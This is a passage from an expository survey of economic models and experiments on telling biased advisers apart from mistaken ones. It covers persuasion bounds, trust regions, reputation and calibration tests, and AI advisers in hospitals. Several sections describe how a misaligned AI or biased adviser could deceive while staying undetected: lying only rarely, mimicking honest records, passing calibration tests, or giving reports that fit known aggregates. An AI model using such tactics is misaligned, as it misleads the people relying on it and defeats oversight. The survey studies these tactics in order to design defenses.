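correct guesses. In other words, the AI's advice removes at most half of the errors she would have made without it. She can always expect at least n/2 correct guesses on her own, so advice can multiply her score by at most 3/2.

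The proof starts from a trade-off between her correct guesses and the "yes" guesses the AI gets from her. Each question earns one point if her guess is correct and another if it is "yes", so it can earn both only when the true answer is "yes". If P is the expected number of true "yes" answers among the n questions, her expected numbers of correct guesses and "yes" guesses therefore add up to at most n + P.

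The second step shows that the AI can always get a fair amount. It could draw a second string at random from the prior and show her both strings without revealing which is real. Wherever either string has a "yes", the probability of "yes" is at least one half, so she is willing to guess "yes". The AI's best rule must do at least as well as this one, which limits what she can gain.

The judge's case is a single question with P = 0.3. The prosecutor gets 0.6 convictions per defendant, so the trade-off leaves the judge with at most 1 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.7 correct verdicts per defendant, the same as she would get without the prosecutor. Yachbes and Tardos show that the receiver also gains nothing when the questions have independent answers, however many there are, because the AI can slant each one separately.

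Correlated answers make this harder, because a message that slants one answer also carries information about the others. In one example with six questions, the receiver expects 3.1 correct guesses on her own and 3.9 with the AI's advice, a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. The AI gets 5 "yes" guesses, compared with the 5.8 it would have got if the answers had been independent with the same individual probabilities. The largest possible factor is still unknown, but it is between 39/31 and 3/2.

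A gain above the limit rules out a fully informed AI that steered receivers toward "yes" on every question as effectively as possible. For example, receivers who would have got 3 of 6 answers right alone might get 5 right with an AI's help, when the limit is 4.5. That AI may have been honest, but it may also have had a different goal, been unable to commit to a rule, or steered receivers badly. It might also have had information about only part of the state, a case that Yachbes and Tardos leave for future work. A gain below the limit doesn't count against the AI, because an honest system with poor information could help just as little.

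The factor of 3/2 is not useful when receivers would get more than two-thirds of the answers right on their own, because even perfect advice couldn't raise their score by half. The analyst should instead check whether the advice removed more than half of their errors. If she knows that the answers are independent, any gain at all contradicts the model.

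## What if the receivers are credulous, cautious or biased themselves?

Upward-biased advice left the average action at 0.5 because the receivers understood their adviser and corrected for him. Suppose instead that some of them believe whatever he says. He adds e to the true number in every report, and a share λ of receivers are credulous and choose ω + e. The others know about the exaggeration, subtract it and choose ω. The average action is then

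E[a] = 0.5 + λe

(This ignores the top of the range, where he can't add the full amount without reporting a number above 1.)

Exaggeration now moves the average, but the average identifies only the product λe, the share of receivers who believe the exaggeration times its size. An average of 0.56 could mean that half the receivers believed an exaggeration of 0.12 or that all of them believed one of 0.06.

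Records that include the state make it possible to tell these cases apart. When ω is 0.4, some of the first audience choose 0.40 and the rest choose 0.52, while everyone in the second chooses 0.46. A log of the reports alongside the true numbers would show the exaggeration directly.

Neither record shows why the reports were too high. If receivers trust the adviser fully, an honest adviser whose instrument reads 0.06 too high would lead them to the same action in every state as one who added 0.06 on purpose. Noise is easier to exclude, because errors that average zero leave the average action at 0.5 even when receivers believe every report. With credulous receivers, a shifted average is therefore evidence of systematic error or strategic bias, but it can't be used to tell the two apart.

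### How far to exaggerate to a mixed audience

A strategic adviser's choice of e will depend on his audience. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies an upwardly biased adviser who faces credulous receivers or finds it costly to misreport. It finds that he inflates his reports, but that they can still fully reveal what he knows. The squared-loss example shows how both can be true.

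Suppose the true number has no upper limit, so that the adviser never runs out of room, and that he sends one report to the whole audience. If he adds a little more to it, every receiver's action rises by the same amount. The credulous ones believe him, and the others subtract a fixed e whatever he says. He therefore keeps adding until the average action is his favourite, ω + b. Since the average action is ω + λe, this gives

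e = b/λ

When the adviser's bias b is 0.12 and half the audience is credulous, he adds 0.24 to the truth, ω. The sophisticated receivers subtract 0.24 and choose exactly ω. If the whole audience were sophisticated, an adviser with the same bias could tell them only which of two intervals contained ω. The credulous receivers restrain him, because more exaggeration would push their actions too high even for him, but their own actions are still 0.24 above ω.

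In this equilibrium the average action exceeds the average true number by exactly b, whatever the share of credulous receivers. An analyst who trusted the model could infer the adviser's bias from this difference without knowing λ or e. But she would have to assume that the adviser knew how credulous the receivers were, and that the other receivers knew how much the adviser exaggerated. She would also have to rule out an honest adviser with a faulty instrument.

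The equilibrium breaks down when reports have a ceiling. If the true number ω lies between 0 and 1, an adviser who adds 0.24 can't add the full amount once ω passes 0.76. If only a tenth of receivers were credulous, he would want to add 1.2, which is more than the whole range.

### Senders who reveal too much and receivers who trust too much

An experimenter can set the adviser's bias, which is hard to observe outside the laboratory. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, paired subjects as senders and receivers. The state s was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely, and only the sender saw it. After reading his message, the receiver chose an action a, a whole number from 1 to 9. In the baseline sessions she earned 110 − 10|s − a|^1.4 points, so she did best by matching the state. The sender's payoff had the same form,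 except that his ideal action was s + d, where d was his bias.

Cheap-talk theory predicts the following for the equilibrium that conveys the most information:

| Sender's bias d | States that share a message | Receiver's actions | Correlation of states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1 and 3; 5, 7 and 9 | 2, 7 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 1, 6 | 0.71 |
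| 4 | All | 5 | 0 |

Senders conveyed less as d rose, as the theory predicts, and average payoffs were very close to its predictions. But the subjects communicated more than the theory predicts. When d was 4, messages should have been meaningless, but states, messages and actions were all positively correlated.

In that treatment, the message "5" carried information about the state. When senders used it, the state was 1 in 44 percent of cases, 5 in 29 percent, 3 in 16 percent, and 7 or 9 in the remaining 11 percent. If the message had been uninformative, each of the five states would have accounted for 20 percent. Two kinds of sender probably used it. A sender who sees 1 wants an action of 5, so a simple liar names that number, while a truthful sender says "5" when the state is 5.

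With those frequencies and the baseline payoffs, a receiver who heard "5" would have done best to choose 3, earning about 80 points on average. If she had taken the message at face value, she would have earned about 70.

Cai and Wang could assign about three-quarters of their subjects to a type. The simplest senders always told the truth, and the simplest receivers always believed them. At the next level of sophistication, senders named the action they wanted and receivers subtracted d from what they heard. Subjects showed no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds. In some sessions the senders had only noisy information about the state, which made no noticeable difference to the results.

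An analyst who applied equilibrium theory to these records would underestimate the bias. In theory, states and actions can be correlated only if d is at most 2.5, but among these subjects they were correlated when d was 4. She couldn't have spotted the error from the average payoffs, which were about what the theory predicts.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar over-communication among Taiwanese subjects, who played a five-state game and a simpler three-state one. Vespa and Wilson, in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, gave each receiver two advisers and a two-part decision. The large majority of advisers exaggerated the truth in their own interest.

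Their receivers did correct for this, but they used rules of thumb. When both advisers leaned the same way on an issue, receivers commonly took the recommendation that looked least exaggerated and subtracted a fixed amount. When the advisers leaned in opposite directions, receivers averaged the two recommendations, giving more weight to the less biased adviser. They treated the two issues separately, even where comparing the advice across them would have revealed the truth.

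Fixed discounts add another unknown to the average action. If every receiver subtracts c from a report exaggerated by e, the average action rises by e − c. A rise of 0.06 could come from an exaggeration of 0.12 and a discount of 0.06, or from an exaggeration of 0.30 and a discount of 0.24. If the discount is larger than the exaggeration, upward-biased advice lowers the average action.

### Using advice without judging the adviser

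Subjects in these experiments may have trusted too much because they didn't think hard enough about the sender's motives. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, removed motives. Their 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball that a computer drew from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. A computerised adviser, pictured as a robot, recommended a colour. The adviser was equally likely to be perfect, which meant it was always right, or defective, which meant it was right only half the time.

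Each round had two draws. Advice on the first was free. Participants then decided whether to buy the same robot's advice on the second for 5 points, when a correct guess earned 500. They did not yet know whether the first recommendation had been right, but its colour was a clue. With seven green balls in the jar, a perfect robot says "green" 70 percent of the time and a defective one 50 percent, so

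P(perfect | green) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.58

P(perfect | blue) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.38

After a first "blue", the robot's next recommendation would be right about 69 percent of the time. Guessing green without any advice is right 70 percent of the time, so a Bayesian would buy after "green" and decline after "blue".

The participants bought equally often in both cases. Bregolin and colleagues also asked 99 of them how likely the robot was to be perfect. With seven green balls, the average answer was only 4.8 percentage points higher after "green" than after "blue", whereas Bayes' rule implies a gap of about 21 points. About half of these participants never changed their opinion of the robot after its advice. Those who thought the robot more likely to be perfect did not buy more of its advice.

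But participants tended to follow the advice they received, and were rightly more willing to do so when it matched the more common colour. They learned about the ball from the advice, but very little about the adviser.

The clue in this experiment was weak, and participants earned nothing for judging the robot accurately. People may be more attentive in a market where bad advice leads to visible losses. Still, the result is a reason not to treat demand as evidence of quality, since some customers may keep consulting an adviser because they never ask whether the advice is good.

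### Receivers who plan for the worst

Receivers can also trust advice too little. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the adviser honestly reports his belief about the state with probability α and otherwise may send any message. The receiver chooses the rule for using advice that gives her the highest expected payoff in the worst case.

They prove that her best rule always has a *trust region*, a set of reports that she takes at face value. She treats any report outside it as if it were on the edge. In their example from radiology, a model estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant. A doctor using this rule would accept a moderate estimate but adjust an extreme one to the edge of the region, and would want other evidence before treating a diagnosis as nearly certain.

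If there are only two states, such as malignant and benign, the trust region is an interval around the prior. It shrinks to the prior itself when α is one half or less, so the receiver ignores the adviser completely. To see why, suppose the adviser knows the state. When α is 0.4, a misaligned adviser could lie five times out of six. Half of all reports would then be false in either state (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5), and a report would carry no information. When α is above one half, even a misaligned adviser who always lied couldn't make half of the reports false.

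With more than two states, an adviser has to spread its lies over more alternatives to hide the truth. The threshold can then be as low as one divided by the number of states, or 25 percent with four states, provided that any information helps the receiver decide.

For an example with numbers, let the state be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the adviser's honest estimates of the chance of a 1 be spread evenly from 0 to 1. The receiver has a squared loss, so she chooses the probability she acts on. Dworczak and Smolin's formula for symmetric cases gives:

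| Probability that the adviser is honest | Trust region | Honest reports that she cuts back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.5 only | All |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 72% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 16% |

### An honest adviser whose receivers bunch

The paper is about how to use advice, but its rule also affects what an analyst can infer from receivers' actions. Suppose every adviser is honest, but receivers fear that a quarter are not. Receivers then choose exactly 0.36 in 36 percent of cases and exactly 0.64 in another 36 percent, and the rest of their actions are spread between those points. The receivers' caution alone produces these two clumps of actions, but a strategic adviser with b at 0.12 also produces two clumps.

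Basic cheap talk with a biased adviser rules out a continuous range of actions, so actions between the clumps are a clue that it doesn't explain the pattern. They are easy to miss when receivers are more fearful. With α at 0.6, the clumps are only 0.1 apart and hold nine-tenths of the actions, so measurement error could hide the rest.

Knowing the true states helps more. In a cheap-talk equilibrium with squared losses, the true state averages 0.64 when the receiver chooses 0.64. With a cautious receiver and an honest adviser, it averages 0.82, because the reports that lead to that action are spread evenly from 0.64 to 1. The average would fall to 0.64 only if a quarter of the advisers really were misaligned and did as much harm as they could. A gap like this shows that receivers distrusted the advice more than it deserved, but not whether they followed a deliberate rule.

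Dworczak and Smolin also show that the trust region need not be symmetric. If the receiver's losses are larger in state 1, the region shifts towards higher beliefs, even with the same adviser. An analyst who ignored the receiver's payoffs could mistake this shift for bias in the advice.

When the receiver has only two actions and no information of her own, the best cautious rule is nearly always to trust every report or none. The judge, for example, would be right in 70 percent of cases if she acquitted everyone. If she instead follows an adviser who knows the truth, the worst case is that he is wrong whenever he isn't honest, so she is right with probability at least α. She therefore follows him if α is above 0.7 and ignores him if it is below.

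A judge who puts α at 0.75 will convict 30 percent of defendants on the word of an honest adviser, and one who puts it at 0.65 will convict nobody. The second judge's record is identical to the one left by a prosecutor who can't commit and whom nobody believes. (People may also fail to respond to advice because changing what they usually do takes effort, so a flat response isn't always a sign of distrust.)

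### Receivers who misperceive what happened

Some receivers misjudge outcomes rather than advice. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI system could detect a user's cognitive bias from her choices alone. Their user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown success rate, and learns from the results. In each round, she randomly draws a success rate for every option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. This method, *Thompson sampling*, leads her to try options she is unsure about and gradually settle on the one that seems best.

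The simplest bias in the paper is fixed. The user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option with true success rate μ therefore seems to her to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u at 0.75 and v at 0.15, four options change as follows:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
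| Rate the biased user perceives | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options really have the success rates in the second row. Both start with the same beliefs, so their first choices have the same distribution. For any given option, the two users are equally likely to perceive a success, so their updated beliefs also have the same distribution, and so do their second choices. The same argument applies to every later round, so both users produce any given sequence of choices with the same probability, however long the record.

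In simulations with 10,000 users of each kind, statistical classifiers given only the users' choices identified the user's type correctly half the time, no better than chance. A simulated observer who was also given the actual outcomes could tell the types apart.

The theorem also applies to advice if the four options are advisers and a success is a recommendation that turns out well. Judging by the user's choices, the third adviser would then seem to be right 51 percent of the time, when he is really right 60 percent. An analyst who saw only the choices couldn't tell whether the adviser was worse or the user had misjudged his results. The misjudgment can even reverse the ranking. With u at 0.3 and v at 0.8, the worst adviser seems to be right 70 percent of the time and the best one 50 percent, so the user would increasingly choose the worst.

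### Forcing failures to expose a bias

Confirmation bias grows with the user's confidence, so it isn't fixed in this way. In the paper's second model, the user always recognises a success, but the surer she is that the option is good, the more likely she is to read a failure as a success. Biechy and colleagues show that, under a condition on her starting beliefs about the other options, she has a positive chance of sticking with an inferior option for ever. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 users became locked in to an option that succeeded only half the time.

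An observer who can interfere with the outcomes can expose this bias by making an option that the user already trusts fail many times in a row. An unbiased user lowers her opinion of the option and abandons it, while a user with strong confirmation bias reads most of the failures as successes and stays with it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to classify 95 percent of users correctly, assuming both types were equally common. When users were free to choose and the observer could only make the option fail when they picked it, reaching the same accuracy took 27 rounds.

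The method can fail completely to detect a fixed bias. If v is 0, the user never mistakes a failure for a success, so she sees the forced failures just as an unbiased user would, and the two remain indistinguishable. If v is above 0, forced failures distinguish her from an unbiased user, because she perceives some of them as successes. The paper doesn't establish how quickly this would reveal her bias or which interventions would work best. It also leaves open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from the user's choices without intervening.

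These results come from mathematical models and simulated users, and real people might abandon a service long before its sixteenth failure in a row. They might also leave because they are annoyed or tired rather than because they think the option is bad. Biechy and colleagues say that fabricated outcomes should be prohibited, and that any test on real users should have their consent, keep the stakes low and rely on counter-evidence the users can verify.

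## Does a long record of advice reveal the adviser's motives?

A long record can show that an adviser is wrong more often than honest experts are, or that his errors tend to go in one direction, but it doesn't show why. The length of the record needed depends heavily on how often he distorts his advice.

Suppose an analyst knows that honest advisers are right 80 percent of the time and biased ones 60 percent. Receivers follow every recommendation, and she later learns which recommendations were right. She starts with even odds that the adviser is honest. Each correct recommendation multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and each wrong one by 0.2/0.4, or 1/2.

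It is easier to add the logarithms of these factors than to multiply them. If the adviser is in fact honest, each case adds on average

D = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.0915

so the number of cases that brings her to expected odds of 20 to 1 is

n = ln(20)/D = 3.00/0.0915 ≈ 33

Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the adviser is biased, she needs slightly fewer cases, about 29, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that he is. Luck can change the odds a lot in a record this short. An honest adviser is right about 26 times in 33 on average, but if he were right only 24 times, the odds that he is honest would be 2 to 1.

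An adviser who is right only 60 percent of the time is making little effort to hide his motives. Suppose instead that he knows as much as an honest adviser and reverses his advice in one case in twenty. He is then right 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77 percent of the time. D falls to 0.0026, and the analyst needs about 1,140 cases. When the gap in accuracy is small, D is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

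The cases must also be independent. An AI system with one false belief about a drug may make the same mistake for every patient who might take it, so a thousand such mistakes are hardly better evidence of its motives than a single one.

### Errors that lean one way

The analyst can do better if she knows which way the adviser would lean. Suppose half of patients need an opioid, and an honest adviser recommends one to 80 percent of those who need it and 20 percent of those who don't. A biased adviser makes his reversals in one direction only, from physiotherapy to opioids. If he still reverses one recommendation in twenty, he recommends opioids to 82 percent of the first group and 28 percent of the second. His accuracy is 77 percent, as before, but his errors now have a pattern:

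| What the analyst compares with an honest adviser | Cases for expected odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| How often he is right | 1,140 |
| How often he recommends an opioid | 600 |
| How often he recommends one to each group | 330 |

The second row doesn't even require her to know who needed the drug, provided she knows that half of patients did.

But an honest adviser whose sources overstated the drug's benefits could also recommend it to 82 and 28 percent. The 330 cases would be evidence that the adviser leans towards opioids, but the cause could be strategic bias or systematic error. A longer record would give a more precise estimate of the lean without making either explanation more likely.

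### Advisers who protect a reputation

An adviser who knows that receivers check his record may vary the share of his advice that he distorts. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. An adviser earns credibility by being reliably accurate, and at some point he may benefit from using it to mislead receivers.

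Suppose a biased adviser gains 1 from misleading the receiver in an ordinary case and 10 from misleading her in one large case at the end of the year. She learns the truth after each case and will ignore him after his first lie. As long as she trusts him enough to listen when the large case comes, he does best by advising honestly until then and lying in that case. His record before the large case is therefore the same as an honest adviser's, however many cases it contains.

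This example assumes that he always knows the truth, so a single wrong recommendation gives him away. In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque extended Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is noisy, such as insiders and market gurus. An honest guru is sometimes wrong too, so the public can't be sure that a false announcement was a lie. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding him out.

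Noise makes it hard to detect the adviser who reverses one recommendation in twenty. He is wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an honest adviser. If the receiver is 90 percent sure that he is honest and he then gets a case wrong, her confidence falls only to 88.7 percent. If honest advisers were never wrong, that one error would reduce her confidence to zero.

The adviser could protect himself further by lying less often as his record grows. Suppose he reverses his advice with probability 1/20 in the first case, 1/21 in the second, 1/22 in the third and so on. The evidence in each case is proportional to the square of that probability, and these squares have a finite sum. Even an endless record would on average shift the odds by only about 6 percent. The number of lies has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly, with about six in the first 10,000 cases. An adviser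 with this kind of bias can therefore avoid detection forever, but only by lying so rarely that he does little harm.

Reputation improves the advice but makes the adviser's motives harder to infer. In the model in *Good Lies* (2019), a decision maker who hears only the truth learns about the expert's ability but not his bias. If he sometimes misreports, she learns about both, so she gets worse advice now but may be better at choosing whom to consult later.

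### Honest advisers who avoid looking biased

Benabou and Laroque, like Sobel, assumed that an honest adviser tells the truth. Morris dropped this assumption in *Political Correctness* (2001). In his model, a good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always wants a higher action. The state is 0 or 1, and the adviser sees a noisy signal of it. After each decision, everyone learns the state.

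Suppose for the moment that the good adviser reports her signal, which is right 80 percent of the time, and the bad one always reports 1. The decision maker is 90 percent sure that his adviser is good. If she reports 1 and the state is 0, his confidence falls to 64 percent. If she reports 1 and the state is 1, it still falls, to 88 percent, because a bad adviser is more likely than a good one to report 1 in that state too. His confidence rises only if she reports 0, because a bad adviser never does.

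A good adviser who expects to be consulted again therefore has a reason to report 0 when her signal is 1. A good reputation makes her later advice more useful, so she has this reason even if she doesn't value her reputation for its own sake. Morris proves that if reputational concerns are strong enough, her advice conveys no information.

An adviser's concern for her reputation undermines the test for errors that lean one way. A doctor with no ties to any drug company might recommend physiotherapy to some patients who need opioids, because she fears that a long list of opioid recommendations would make her look as if a company were paying her. Her errors would lean away from the drug. They wouldn't be noise, because they would serve an aim, yet she wants the same outcomes for patients as an analyst would.

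### Doublespeak

So far, the analyst has learned the truth after each case. Many records instead contain many messages about a single fact that nobody confirms, such as whether a drug works. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) shows that even an infinite series of such messages may reveal neither the fact nor the adviser's motives.

In Cheng and Hsiaw's model, the adviser gets a long series of private signals, each right with the same known probability, and sends a message after each one. Suppose the signals are 75 percent accurate and 75 percent of the messages are "1". If the adviser is honest, the state is 1. If he is malevolent and reports the opposite of every signal, the state is 0. The receiver can't tell which is true, and further messages only confirm the 75 percent. Cheng and Hsiaw call this a mirroring equilibrium.

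*Bayesian Doublespeak* also describes a mimicking equilibrium, in which one kind of adviser is honest and the other wants the same action whatever the truth. The main example in the 2022 version is a doctor. An honest doctor passes on what each piece of medical evidence suggests about a drug. A doctor who earns money from prescriptions ignores the evidence and makes 75 percent of his messages favourable, the same share an honest doctor would send if the drug worked.

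Suppose a patient initially believes that the doctor is honest with probability 0.8 and that the drug works with probability 0.5. She therefore assigns probability 0.4 to an honest doctor whose drug works and 0.2 to a paid doctor, whether or not his drug works. In both cases, 75 percent of the doctor's messages are favourable. Her belief that the doctor is honest settles at 0.4/0.6, or 67 percent, and her belief that the drug works settles at 0.5/0.6, or 83 percent, however many messages she receives. Patients who started with different beliefs can keep disagreeing forever.

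Learning the state would help an analyst only in some cases. It would expose an adviser who reported the opposite of his signals, and it would expose the paid doctor if the drug turned out not to work. If the drug did work, his messages would be in the same proportions as an honest doctor's. Letting receivers pay to check the fact doesn't prevent doublespeak in Cheng and Hsiaw's model, because too few of them check. Concern for reputation can prevent doublespeak, but it can also leave only equilibria in which nobody learns anything.

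### Steady advice and revised advice

People try to read motives from a series of messages, and they distrust more than one pattern. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) reports an experiment with 262 participants at Waseda University in Japan. A computer chose a blue or a red pot, which stayed the same for all 10 or 20 rounds. Three of the five balls in the pot matched its colour. In each round, an adviser drew three balls, putting each one back, and told a guesser "blue" or "red". The guesser then guessed the pot's colour.

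An unbiased adviser earned money when the guess was right, and a biased one earned money when the guesser chose a particular colour. The adviser was unbiased with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 1, depending on the condition, and the two kinds of bias were equally likely. In some conditions the guesser also drew a ball of her own each round. In others the adviser was a computer program, and participants knew the rules it followed.

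If the guesser has no ball of her own, theory predicts that she will follow every hint, because even a suspect hint is better than none. But when a human adviser might be biased, guessers followed only about 75 percent of hints. They were significantly less likely to follow a hint that contradicted the previous one, and less likely to follow the same hint the more often the adviser repeated it. When they knew the adviser was unbiased, reversals still made them less likely to follow a hint, but repetition did not. This fits Kamijo and colleagues' explanation that people take steady advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign of ignorance.

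Distrusting steady advice makes some sense, because in theory a biased adviser never changes his hint. Suppose half of advisers are unbiased and simply report the majority colour among each round's three draws. After ten hints of "red" in a row, the guesser should be nearly 99 percent sure that the adviser is biased. But the pot still has a 50.6 percent chance of being red rather than blue, so she should follow the hint anyway. Even if receivers followed every hint, we could therefore infer almost nothing about whether they believed their adviser was honest.

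In practice, how often advisers changed their hints was a poor guide to their motives. After the game, guessers whose advisers had changed their hints more often were more inclined to think those advisers were unbiased. But over ten rounds, unbiased human advisers changed their hints 3.7 times on average and biased ones 2.9 times, a difference that was not statistically significant. Unbiased advisers changed their hints so often largely because they reacted to the latest draws and neglected the earlier ones. About 90 percent of their hints matched the majority colour of the current round.

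Compliance was about 6 percentage points higher with computer advisers than with human ones (standard error 3.5). Most of the gain came from hints by *biased* advisers, which guessers followed about 15 points more often when the adviser was a program. Guessers still penalised a program for reversals when it might be biased, and their resistance to both reversals and repetition disappeared only when they knew it was unbiased. These groups were small, with about 20 guessers in each, and most of the comparable games with human advisers were half as long. Since participants knew the programs' rules, the result may not apply to an AI adviser whose rules are secret.

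Guessers who had a ball of their own were less likely to follow wrong hints. The ball gave them a little evidence that didn't come from the adviser, and they used it to check the advice.

### Why calibration doesn't expose the prosecutor

An analyst who has the true states may want to check whether an adviser is *calibrated*, meaning that half of the cases to which he gives a probability of 50 percent turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability he uses. Good calibration does not show that an adviser is honest, because the strategically biased prosecutor is perfectly calibrated.

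If the adviser assigns a 50 percent probability of guilt to each defendant he flags and zero to each one he clears, both figures are accurate, and his bias affected only his choice of investigation.

A stricter test also rewards a forecaster for separating the guilty from the innocent. One common measure is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, with guilt counted as 1 and innocence as 0. Lower scores are better:

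| Source of the probabilities | Calibrated? | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Saying 30 percent about everyone | Yes | 0.210 |
| Honest laboratory, 70 percent accurate | Yes | 0.181 |
| Prosecutor | Yes | 0.150 |
| Honest laboratory, 80 percent accurate | Yes | 0.143 |
| Perfect test | Yes | 0 |

The prosecutor's forecasts are more accurate than those of one of the two honest laboratories and nearly as accurate as those of the other, so an analyst who ranked these advisers by accuracy would have no reason to single him out. His forecasts do contain information, but none that improves the judge's verdicts.

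### Passing a test without any knowledge

A forecaster can even pass a calibration test without knowing anything about what he is forecasting. Suppose he gives the probability of rain each day. Any fixed rule can fail, because it might rain on exactly the days when the rule gives a probability below 50 percent. If he draws his forecast partly at random, the weather can't depend on the draw. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that some random rule becomes calibrated in the long run whatever the weather.

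Alvaro Sandroni extended the idea in 2003 to a broad class of tests. Take any test that gives its verdict after a fixed number of days, using only the forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose it passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least 95 percent of the time, whatever those probabilities are. The argument treats the test as a game in which nature chooses the probabilities and the forecaster wins if he passes:

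1. If he knew nature's choice, he could report it and would win at least 95 percent of the time.
2. The minimax theorem says that in a game like this, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who can randomise does as well without seeing the other's choice as he would if he saw it.
3. So he has a random strategy that passes at least 95 percent of the time against everything nature could do.

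Expertise is still useful despite the theorem, because an ignorant forecaster can't also guarantee that his forecasts will separate wet days from dry ones. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that comparing two forecasters can identify the one who knows the true probabilities, if one of them does and their forecasts differ enough. But that comparison tests what forecasters know, and a biased adviser may know a great deal, so an analyst can't conclude from good forecasts that an adviser has no agenda.

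### Action rates that are fixed in advance

Sometimes existing data limit what an adviser can claim. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a hospital that knows what share of patients need a treatment but not which ones. The hospital gives an AI system more facts about the patients and asks how those facts relate to need. The AI may be aligned with the hospital or aim to harm it. Either way, its report must fit the known share, or the hospital would detect the lie.

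Suppose 40 percent of patients need a risky treatment, and a new attribute divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent. In truth, the patients who need treatment are exactly those in the smaller group. A misaligned AI can report that two-thirds of the larger group need it and none of the smaller group do. Two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report fits the data. The hospital then treats the entire larger group, none of whom need it.

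The lie raised the share of patients treated from 40 to 60 percent. When fewer patients need treatment, a lie may not leave even that clue. Suppose 30 percent of patients need treatment and the attribute picks out 30 percent of patients. If these are the patients who need treatment, an aligned AI identifies them correctly. If none of them needs it, a misaligned AI can report that all of them do. The hospital treats 30 percent of patients either way, but every treatment is right in the first case and wrong in the second. The hospital could quickly tell the two cases apart by following up the treated patients, but not by counting treatments.

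Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting what the AI can influence. If the attribute picks out only 10 percent of patients in this second hospital, a misaligned AI can cause at most 10 percent to get treatment they don't need. It can't persuade the hospital to treat the other 90 percent, because only 30 percent of all patients need treatment, which is less than half of that group. The drawback is that an aligned AI can help at most 10 percent of patients.

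Receivers can also fix the action rate themselves. In *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026) study *quota rules*, under which the receiver commits in advance to how often she will take each action. The adviser's evidence then affects only which cases get each action. In their example, a chief executive decides to dismiss 10 percent of a division's staff however favorable the manager's evaluations are, so a manager who wants a large division gains nothing by slanting the evaluations.

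Their adviser's payoff is the receiver's payoff, u, plus a bias term, B, that depends only on the action. If q(a) is the share of cases in which she takes action a, his expected payoff is

E[u(a, ω)] + Σ q(a) × B(a)

The quota fixes q, so the second term is the same whatever the adviser tells the receiver. He can improve only the first term, which is her own payoff. Bergemann and colleagues show that when the receiver knows neither the bias B nor what information the adviser could supply, a quota rule protects her best under several worst-case criteria.

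Suppose the judge commits to convicting the 30 percent of defendants who seem most likely to be guilty. If the prosecutor keeps his old investigation, the judge has to choose 30 of the 60 people he flags, and on average 15 of those she convicts will be innocent. If he reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty ones. He gets 30 convictions either way, so if he cares even slightly about justice, he will reveal the truth.

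The adviser who reports a number fits the same formula, because his loss can be written as

(a − ω − b)² = (a − ω)² − 2ba + 2bω + b²

Only the first two terms depend on the receiver's action, and the second, −2ba, doesn't depend on the state. If the receiver commits to spreading her actions evenly from 0 to 1, the average of −2ba is fixed, so the adviser does best by telling her the truth, whether b is 0.12 or 0.3.

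Quotas can force wrong convictions, since the judge must still convict 30 percent of defendants in a year when only 20 percent are guilty. They also work only against a bias that doesn't depend on the state. A quota removes the reason to mislead for a prosecutor who wants more convictions. But the objective of Fudenberg and Liang's misaligned AI is wrong treatments, not more treatments, so it could fill a quota entirely with mistakes.

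Under a quota, the distribution of actions carries no information about the adviser. The judge decides to convict 30 percent of defendants before she hears from the adviser, so she convicts that share whether he is honest, biased or ignorant. Records of who was guilty would show how good his evidence was. But if the quota works as intended, those records couldn't reveal his bias either, because a biased adviser supplies the same evidence as an unbiased one with the same knowledge.

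## How have biased human experts been told apart from mistaken ones?

Most field studies of biased experts compare the same kind of advice under different incentives. An expert who distorts his advice for gain should distort it more when he stands to gain more, while his random errors should stay the same. Some set of gaps in an honest adviser's knowledge can explain any one set of actions, but there is no reason to expect those gaps to vary with his pay.

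Suppose an expert reports a number r about a case in which the true number is ω:

r = ω + s + βz + ε

Here s is his systematic error and ε is noise that averages zero. The incentive z is 1 if he earns more from high reports and 0 if he doesn't, and β is the amount by which the incentive raises his report. A researcher who averages many reports of each kind and subtracts gets

(average r when z = 1) − (average r when z = 0) = β + (difference in average ω) + (difference in average s)

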